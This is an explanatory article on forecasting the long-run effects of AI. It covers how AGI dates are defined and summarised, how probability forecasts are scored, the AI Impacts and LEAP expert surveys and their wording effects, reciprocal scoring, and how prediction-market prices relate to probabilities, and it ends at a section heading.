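# Forecasting the long-run effects of AI with expert surveys, prediction markets and year-by-year scenarios

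## What a long-run AI forecast says and how forecasts are scored

Long-run AI forecasting tries to predict when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, and how that will affect work, science, security and government over the coming years and decades. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all valuable cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date means little without the definition used. Most public forecasts come from expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting platforms, or written scenarios that describe the future year by year. Each method produces a different form of answer to a question such as "when will AI do most cognitive work?"

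In an expert survey, researchers put the question to many people who work on AI and ask each of them for probabilities, such as the chance that it happens by 2035. They then combine the replies into a distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text; its human authors directed, checked and revised it.)

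In a prediction market, the forecast is a price. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for instance, one dollar if AI does most cognitive work before 2035, and under certain conditions a price of 40 cents can be read as a probability of 40%. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, members enter their own probabilities instead of trading, and the site pools and scores them. Sarma and colleagues report that the pooled Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that the site's written definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

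A scenario describes a possible future as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It depicts a company whose AI systems speed up AI research itself, with the decisive acceleration in 2027. The story gives a date but no probability. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Readers would need more information from the authors to turn that into a percentage.

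### What the date refers to

Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed once it is part of widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

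Computer scientists tend to forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists tend to forecast how it will transform the economy. The RAND review gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right if AGI takes fifteen years to have a major effect on work. A company might have a system in 2030 that can do most cognitive work, but hold it back for legal or strategic reasons. Regulators may then take years to approve its use in medicine or finance, and employers have to reorganise jobs around it before any change shows in national statistics.

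Fifteen years would be short compared with electrification in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could take less time, because software spreads faster and a very capable system might help organisations install it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but this is weak evidence that productivity gains will come sooner, because people can try a product long before their employers reorganise work around it.

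Some definitions combine a capability with an effect on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for "transformative AI". He means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals (a capability) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress (an effect). *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is purely a capability. The eight-year gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from the different definitions. Ord gave 2038 again in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin.

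The forecasting target that matters depends on the decision. Security planners have to track what AI systems can do, because a system that helps people break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as it exists. Labour ministries can track economic effects instead, and will usually have more time.

### Median, mode and mean

Even with the target fixed, people compress a distribution into a single year in several ways. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability. For a symmetrical curve the three coincide. Distributions over AI dates are almost never symmetrical, because the event cannot happen in the past but may lie very far in the future, and this gives the curve a long tail to the right. An invented forecaster might spread probability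 as follows:

| Period | Probability | Total by end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2041 | 2% each year | 72% |
| 2042–2061 | 1% each year | 92% |
| Never | 8% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, but this forecaster thinks there is about a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. The median is 2031. The mean is not a finite date, because the forecaster gives "never" an 8% probability. The forum post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (April 2026) explains this problem. If the forecaster counts only the cases in which the event happens, the mean is about 2035. The same forecast can therefore be reported as 2028, 2031 or about 2035. The post's guess is that most people who quote a "timeline" mean the median, which is also what Metaculus reports.

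Kokotajlo's published distribution has this shape, with a peak in 2028 and a median of 2030. It gives only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Unlike the median, the mode also depends on the length of the periods used. In the Forethought essay, Ord divides the same curve by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is therefore the most likely, even though the most likely year falls in the current one.

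Confusion between the mode and the median has distorted public debate. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when his team began drafting *AI 2027*, and it had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the papers had compared an old mode with new medians, though it conceded that it had not reported its old medians prominently. Compared median to median, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than the headlines implied, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to about January 2035.

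The same post lists another statistic that readers can mistake for a median, the date a forecasting model produces in a single run with every input set to its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median date across thousands of runs with varied inputs.

### Calibration and scores

Probability forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Good calibration doesn't necessarily require skill. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can look well calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on each toss of a fair coin.

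One scoring rule, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Another rule, the logarithmic score, is the average of −ln(q) in the version where lower is better, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gave a probability of 0 to something that happened gets an infinite penalty.

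Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is t and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p equals t.

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for ten events, of which seven happen. The first says 70% every time. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven events that happen and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. The second gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that do not, so every squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, and so is the average. Their logarithmic scores are 0.61 and 0.11. The first forecaster is better calibrated, since exactly 70% of the events happened, while the second was slightly too cautious. But only the second could tell the events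 apart, and for anyone with a decision to make, that matters far more than the small fault in calibration.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A Brier score of 0.07 may be impressive on one set of questions but worse than a simple rule would get on another. Muehlhauser therefore wants every exercise to include a baseline, such as a poll of educated non-specialists or a straight extrapolation of the past trend, but few long-range exercises have one.

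### Why long-run forecasts resist scoring

Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found very little. Some old predictions are precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Many others are too vague. A 1964 forecast predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that beats people at chess would count. Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check them. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known modern forecasting tournament, mostly used questions that closed within one to six months.

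A rare exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of them came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, and it fell faster for borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

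In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07, and in effect calls it "not terrible". Even that is hard to justify, because Tetlock and colleagues had picked subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. Someone who knew the right rate and gave it for every country would have scored between 0.05 and 0.19, so 0.07 could reflect a lot of skill or none. The comparison of specialists with generalists is better evidence, because both groups answered the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues list several limitations, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. They also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI doesn't fit that description well.

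Researchers can check whether the numbers in a long-run forecast are consistent before the outcome is known, although consistent numbers can still be wrong. If the chance of an event is f in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A yearly risk of 1% therefore comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks or averaging them gives the wrong answer (100% and 1%, respectively).

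Long waits for answers also make it harder for forecasters to improve. They learn by predicting, checking and adjusting, and a 25-year question allows hardly any rounds of that. Sempere suspects that they may even learn the wrong lesson from short questions, where "things will change more slowly than you think" is usually good advice. His example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. There is about a two-in-three chance that twenty years will pass without one, and if they do, a forecaster who says 0% will have a better record throughout than one who says 2%. If the catastrophe then happens in the fiftieth year, their Brier scores over the whole period are still almost equal, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. Only the logarithmic score separates them sharply. For some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, scores would no longer matter to anyone by the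 time a "yes" proved correct.

AGI, on any one definition, arrives at most once. If someone gives a 27% chance that it arrives in 2028, neither outcome proves them wrong. Splitting the forecast into yearly questions ("by the end of 2027?", "by the end of 2028?") doesn't add independent tests, because a single arrival date settles them all. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to it.

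Nearer milestones give more outcomes to score, but it takes a great many to tell good probabilities from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, and a critic says the true chance of each is 20%. If each event has probability p, the probability that exactly k of n events happen is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of n. If the forecaster is right, two or fewer of the ten happen 93% of the time (35% for none, 39% for one, 19% for two). If the critic is right, two or fewer still happen 68% of the time. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right, and then learned only that no more than two events had happened, should raise the forecaster's probability of being right from 50% to about 58%. A hundred events make the two easier to tell apart, because fourteen or fewer happen 93% of the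 time at a true chance of 10%, and about 8% of the time at 20%. These calculations assume independent events, but AI milestones tend to share causes. One research breakthrough or chip shortage can affect dozens of them together, so a hundred resolved AI questions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

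## How expert surveys turn opinion into dates and probabilities

The dates of 2060 and 2047 in the RAND review come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The respondents are researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. They know the technology well but do not specialize in forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds and warns readers to treat the answers as one piece of evidence, not as a reliable guide to the truth.

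### From three answers to one curve

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 participants. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions.

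The main question, which 1,714 people answered in 2023, is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. They also had to judge whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, so their answers estimate when the capability will exist.

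Each respondent supplied three points on a curve showing the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) over time. AI Impacts asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI usually within 10, 20 and 50 years.

To turn each person's three answers into a full probability distribution, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail and two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The density at t years from now is t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k), where the denominator makes the total probability 100%. Because only two numbers can be adjusted to fit three points, the fitted curve usually passes near the answers without hitting all of them. The cumulative probability always approaches 100% over time, so a gamma distribution can't represent the view of a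 researcher who thinks that HLMI may never arrive.

Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves by calculating, for each future year, the mean probability of HLMI by that year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

In an invented example, three researchers put the 50% point 10, 20 and 100 years away. Each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), in which the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. After 23 years their probabilities are about 80%, 55% and 15%, which average 50%, so the pooled forecast is 23 years. The median of their three dates is 20 years and the mean is 43. If the most sceptical researcher says 1,000 years instead of 100, the pooled forecast rises only to 28 years, while the mean of the dates rises to 343. Averaging probabilities therefore limits the influence of extreme answers, though less strictly than taking the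 median.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) points out that which family of curves to fit and how to pool them are both judgement calls. The published curve also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Its margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but only because more people answered. A large sample gives a precise estimate of the average opinion even when individual opinions are decades apart.

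### Results since 2016

AI Impacts also asks a separate group of respondents about the "full automation of labor". This arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The four rounds gave these years for a 50% chance:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
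| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had 2059 for HLMI.)

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Dates for nearer milestones moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and respondents in 2023 expected them only one year sooner on average. They expected 21 of the tasks earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, they expected 15 of 18 shared tasks later, even though they expected HLMI itself earlier. So the change in the HLMI date can't simply be the sum of changed expectations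 about the nearer milestones.

AI Impacts released the fourth round in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the milestone dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The round was smaller than the 2023 one, although AI Impacts' own summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The respondents answered in December 2024, so the 2042 date, the newest in the series, does not reflect the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

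### How the wording changes the date

Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 produced later dates when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities than when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years. A respondent with a clear distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. If AI Impacts had used only one version, it would have reported about 2040 with fixed probabilities or about 2057 with fixed years.

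This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the two rounds. The change could still be real, because AI Impacts mixed the two versions in both years. Even the longer of the 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also compared the rounds using only respondents who were given fixed probabilities, and the change was still statistically significant (p = 0.0001).

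The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, or nearly every one. The chance of full automation by a given year should therefore be at least about as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the group asked about occupations gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

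Grace and colleagues do not know why, and mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this could account for the 69-year gap only if many respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The question about occupations also came at the end of a sequence, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job may bring practical obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the later date might be the more careful one, or the earlier questions might have made respondents dwell too much on the hardest cases.

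Grace and colleagues obtained a third estimate indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Extending these rates forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires machines to match people in every area, including the slowest, and 19 years is only the median.

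The survey's dates for two nearly equivalent milestones are 69 years apart, so neither date means much on its own. Someone who quotes "2047" as the view of AI researchers could quote "2116" from the same survey with almost equal justification. A larger sample would not help, because it would reduce random variation but not the effect of the wording. The trend is more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions much the same. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which is better evidence that opinion has changed than either date is of when AI will reach the milestones.

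Wording also affects the probabilities that respondents give. In 2023 AI Impacts asked three versions of a question about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The share of respondents who gave this a chance of at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the versions. The share was 47% for the version about the outcome in general and 51% for a version that mentioned only human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is just one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in general. The difference is small enough to be chance, but respondents clearly didn't give the narrower event a lower probability, as they should have.

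AI Impacts is more favourable in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where it considers a median of at least 5% to be a robust finding because it held across different wordings. Each person who completed the survey answered two of four versions of the question about outcomes of this kind, and the 2023 medians were 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. These medians are much closer together than the two dates for human-level AI. But in every version, respondents had to give a percentage without seeing any examples of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

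In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

### Who answers

With a 10% response rate, the people who reply could differ a lot from those who don't. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave extinction or a comparable disaster at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the 90% who didn't reply held that view, to about 95%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone can't rule them out.

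AI Impacts tried to limit this problem in 2022 and 2023 by paying participants and by telling people little about the subject before they agreed to take part. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups of researchers they could compare. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts or campaigners dominated the sample. Grace and colleagues also cite an older analysis of 199 surveys, which found that a response rate of around 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, though a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

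Survey results also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts invites people who publish at certain venues, and Portfolio reports that this probably leaves out many researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less there in recent years. These researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they also have financial and personal reasons to expect rapid progress, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the average more accurate. Among those who replied in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those with one from North America. A change in who works in the field could therefore move the pooled date even if no one changed their forecast.

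Adding four venues in 2023 apparently did not change the overall results much, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the full sample.

### Whether the date keeps receding

A common objection to all such forecasts is that human-level AI has always been about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which gives the objection some support. If forecasters always name a date at this distance, their dates reflect their habits and are very little evidence about AI. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

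The data are too weak to establish that forecasters habitually place AI 15 to 25 years away. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The predictions were public statements that somebody happened to collect, and people who expect AI soon are probably more likely to make one. The forecasters also used different definitions of AI, and most gave a single year without probabilities.

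Repeated surveys of a similar population are a better test, because a constant horizon would move the predicted date one year later for every year that passes. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for HLMI instead moved 19 years earlier over eight years. It was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. However, only the two latest rounds fall between 15 and 25 years, and they would look the same if researchers had just adopted the habit of predicting HLMI at that distance. If the horizon stayed near 18 years through several more rounds, that would support Armstrong and Sotala's claim.

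### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, so a change in results between rounds can reflect different respondents as well as changed opinions. Researchers can avoid this by surveying the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, did this with some of the 2016 respondents, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting.

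The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey experts repeatedly. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out a monthly schedule. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly on geopolitical questions.

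These groups serve as comparisons. Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of AI, but they have a record of good prediction that most AI experts lack. The public provides a rough baseline of the kind Muehlhauser wanted. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

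Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. This could help with problems like the gap between tasks and occupations, because researchers can check whether two people disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently. But panel members drop out, and those who answer questions about AI every month may come to think about it differently from colleagues who don't.

In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of a scale by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century (electricity), Level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture), and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters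 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the rise, which is modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The averages also treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is a convention of the scale rather than a measurement. The level that each person thought most likely shows the change more clearly. The share of experts who chose the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%, and the most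 common choice among superforecasters moved from the technology of the decade to the technology of the century.

### What the 2050 date for AGI means

The eighth wave also asked about AGI, with a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the institute's post paraphrases this as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder still.)

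Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Then, assuming this happens, they gave the year they expected it. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The headline date of 2050 is the year by which the experts see an even chance of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. They leave a 20% chance that it doesn't, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, around seven years after the headline date. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two answers doesn't give exactly the median of the products.

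The AI Impacts date is hard to compare for the same reason. The 2042 date covers every task, including physical work, so it should be later than a date for non-physical work alone. But it comes from different people, who answered sixteen months earlier and considered only whether the machines would be feasible. LEAP's AGI must also be on sale at a limited price, and half of the panel must have recognised it. On a shorter-term question in the same wave, about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the superforecasters again expected faster progress than the experts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that experts' recent forecasts were mostly too slow, so both groups may still be too cautious.

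### Rewarding forecasters before the outcome is known

LEAP will settle its AGI question by the panel's later opinion rather than by an observed fact such as a test score, a method known as intersubjective resolution. This suits concepts that no single measurement captures, and it means the institute doesn't have to decide alone whether a system counts as AGI. But forecasters have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. If AGI arrived in 2040 and the panel took five years to agree that it had, the correct answer would be 2045.

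Forecasters on a long-run question may wait decades for their score. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a solution in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They divide skilled forecasters into groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. That median is available as soon as everyone has answered, so the organisers can pay people at once, even for a question about 2100.

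Suppose reciprocal scoring gives a forecaster a penalty of (r − m)², where r is her answer and m is the other group's median. She minimizes her average penalty by answering with the expected value of m. If she believes that the other group's members are well informed and trying to be accurate, her best guess of their median will be close to her best guess of the truth. They reason the same way about her group, so it makes sense for everyone to work carefully on the question itself. In an experiment on questions whose answers later became known, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under an ordinary scoring rule.

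The incentive weakens when a forecaster knows something that the others do not. A researcher who has seen unpublished results might believe that a milestone has a 60% chance, but expect the other group to say 30%. She earns most by saying 30%, so the pooled forecast leaves out what she knows. The same thing happens if everyone expects the others to repeat a familiar number. The problem is smaller when a panel votes after the event, because its members have seen the evidence by then and can credit a forecaster who was right because of private information. The experiment with settled questions is encouraging, but it can't show that the forecasters' shared assumptions will hold for several decades.

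### The 23% that was not a probability

The founding report on LEAP presented a prediction of opinion as a prediction of events, which is an easy mistake to make. The institute had described three possible states of AI in 2030, after slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

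To see why this is wrong, let S be the share of the panel that chooses "rapid" in 2030. The panelists were estimating S, and very different beliefs produce the same estimate:

| Belief about 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| 23% chance that everyone chooses it, 77% chance that nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| Certainty that exactly 23% choose it | 23% | 0% |
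| 40% chance that 57.5% choose it, 60% chance that nobody does | 23% | 40% |

An expert who holds the belief in the middle row is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario. If a majority vote decides whether the rapid scenario happened, an expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to just under 46%. The upper limit is 23% divided by 50%, because if S exceeded one half more often than that, its average would be above 23%. The 23% is exactly the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". This equals the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel is certain to agree and to be right.

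In November 2025 a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the institute could not report probabilities because it had never asked for them. The institute agreed and corrected the report, which now gives what the question asked for: the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

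Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario required ambitious progress by 2030, which left no option for people who expected less. Panelists were told to choose the best match, which partly addresses this, because someone who expects AI to stagnate can still choose "slow". But a vote for "slow" may then mean that the panelist expects what the scenario describes, or much less, and the total doesn't separate the two. Correcting how the 23% was reported didn't fix this, because the problem comes from the scenarios the survey offered.

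A later study by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities also used scenarios for 2030, and surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The Ukrainian news site Channel 24 reports in *Переобулись* that they gave moderate progress a probability of about 47% and rapid progress 14%. In the rapid scenario, AI can complete years of research in days and perform as well as the chief executive of a large company. The difference between 14% and 23% doesn't measure the effect of the wording, because the participants were different people. But the 14% is a probability of the scenario itself. Readers of the original LEAP report wrongly thought they had been given such a probability.

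## How prediction markets and forecasting platforms produce a probability

Prediction markets combine people's opinions through trade, whereas in a survey researchers decide how to combine the answers. Each participant in the market chooses how much money to bet on an opinion. Their trades produce one price, which journalists and analysts often quote as a probability.

### From a contract to a price

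The standard "yes" contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who wants to bet against the event buys the "no" contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Exactly one of the two pays out, so when "yes" costs 40 cents, "no" costs about 60 cents.

Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, matches traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell. Suppose the book holds 1,000 "yes" contracts for sale at 40 cents and another 1,000 at 45 cents. A newcomer who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain 20 cents on each of the cheaper contracts and 15 cents on each of the rest. After she buys them all, the lowest remaining offer is above 45 cents. People who disagree with her now have more reason to sell, and the price settles when nobody wants to stake more money.

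Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) show in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that if traders have logarithmic utility, meaning they value each doubling of wealth equally, the market price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. At a price π, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, so each position is proportional to the trader's disagreement with the price. A negative number means betting against the event. Purchases have to match sales, which happens only when π equals the weighted average. For example, if three equally rich traders believe the probability is 20%, 40% and 90%, the price is 50 cents.

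The economist Charles Manski had objected that nobody had justified reading prices as probabilities. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2004) assumes that traders care only about expected profit, so they stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. The price then settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price. With the same three traders, the price is 40 cents instead of 50. The price π alone shows only that the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π², or between 16% and 64% when the price is 40 cents. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by June 2003 cost 75 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the traders' average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%.

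Traders who stake everything are an extreme case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, the price is typically within about one point of the average belief. The gap grows when beliefs are further apart and when the price is close to zero or $1. Both conditions are common in long-run AI questions, where informed people disagree by decades and consider many of the most important events unlikely, so the price is a less reliable measure of the average belief there. The price also doesn't show how much traders disagree. In Manski's model, a price of 50 cents is compatible with nearly all traders believing the probability is 50%, and with half believing it is close to 0% and half close to 100%. Manski preferred to ask people for their probabilities directly.

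### Real money, play money and no money

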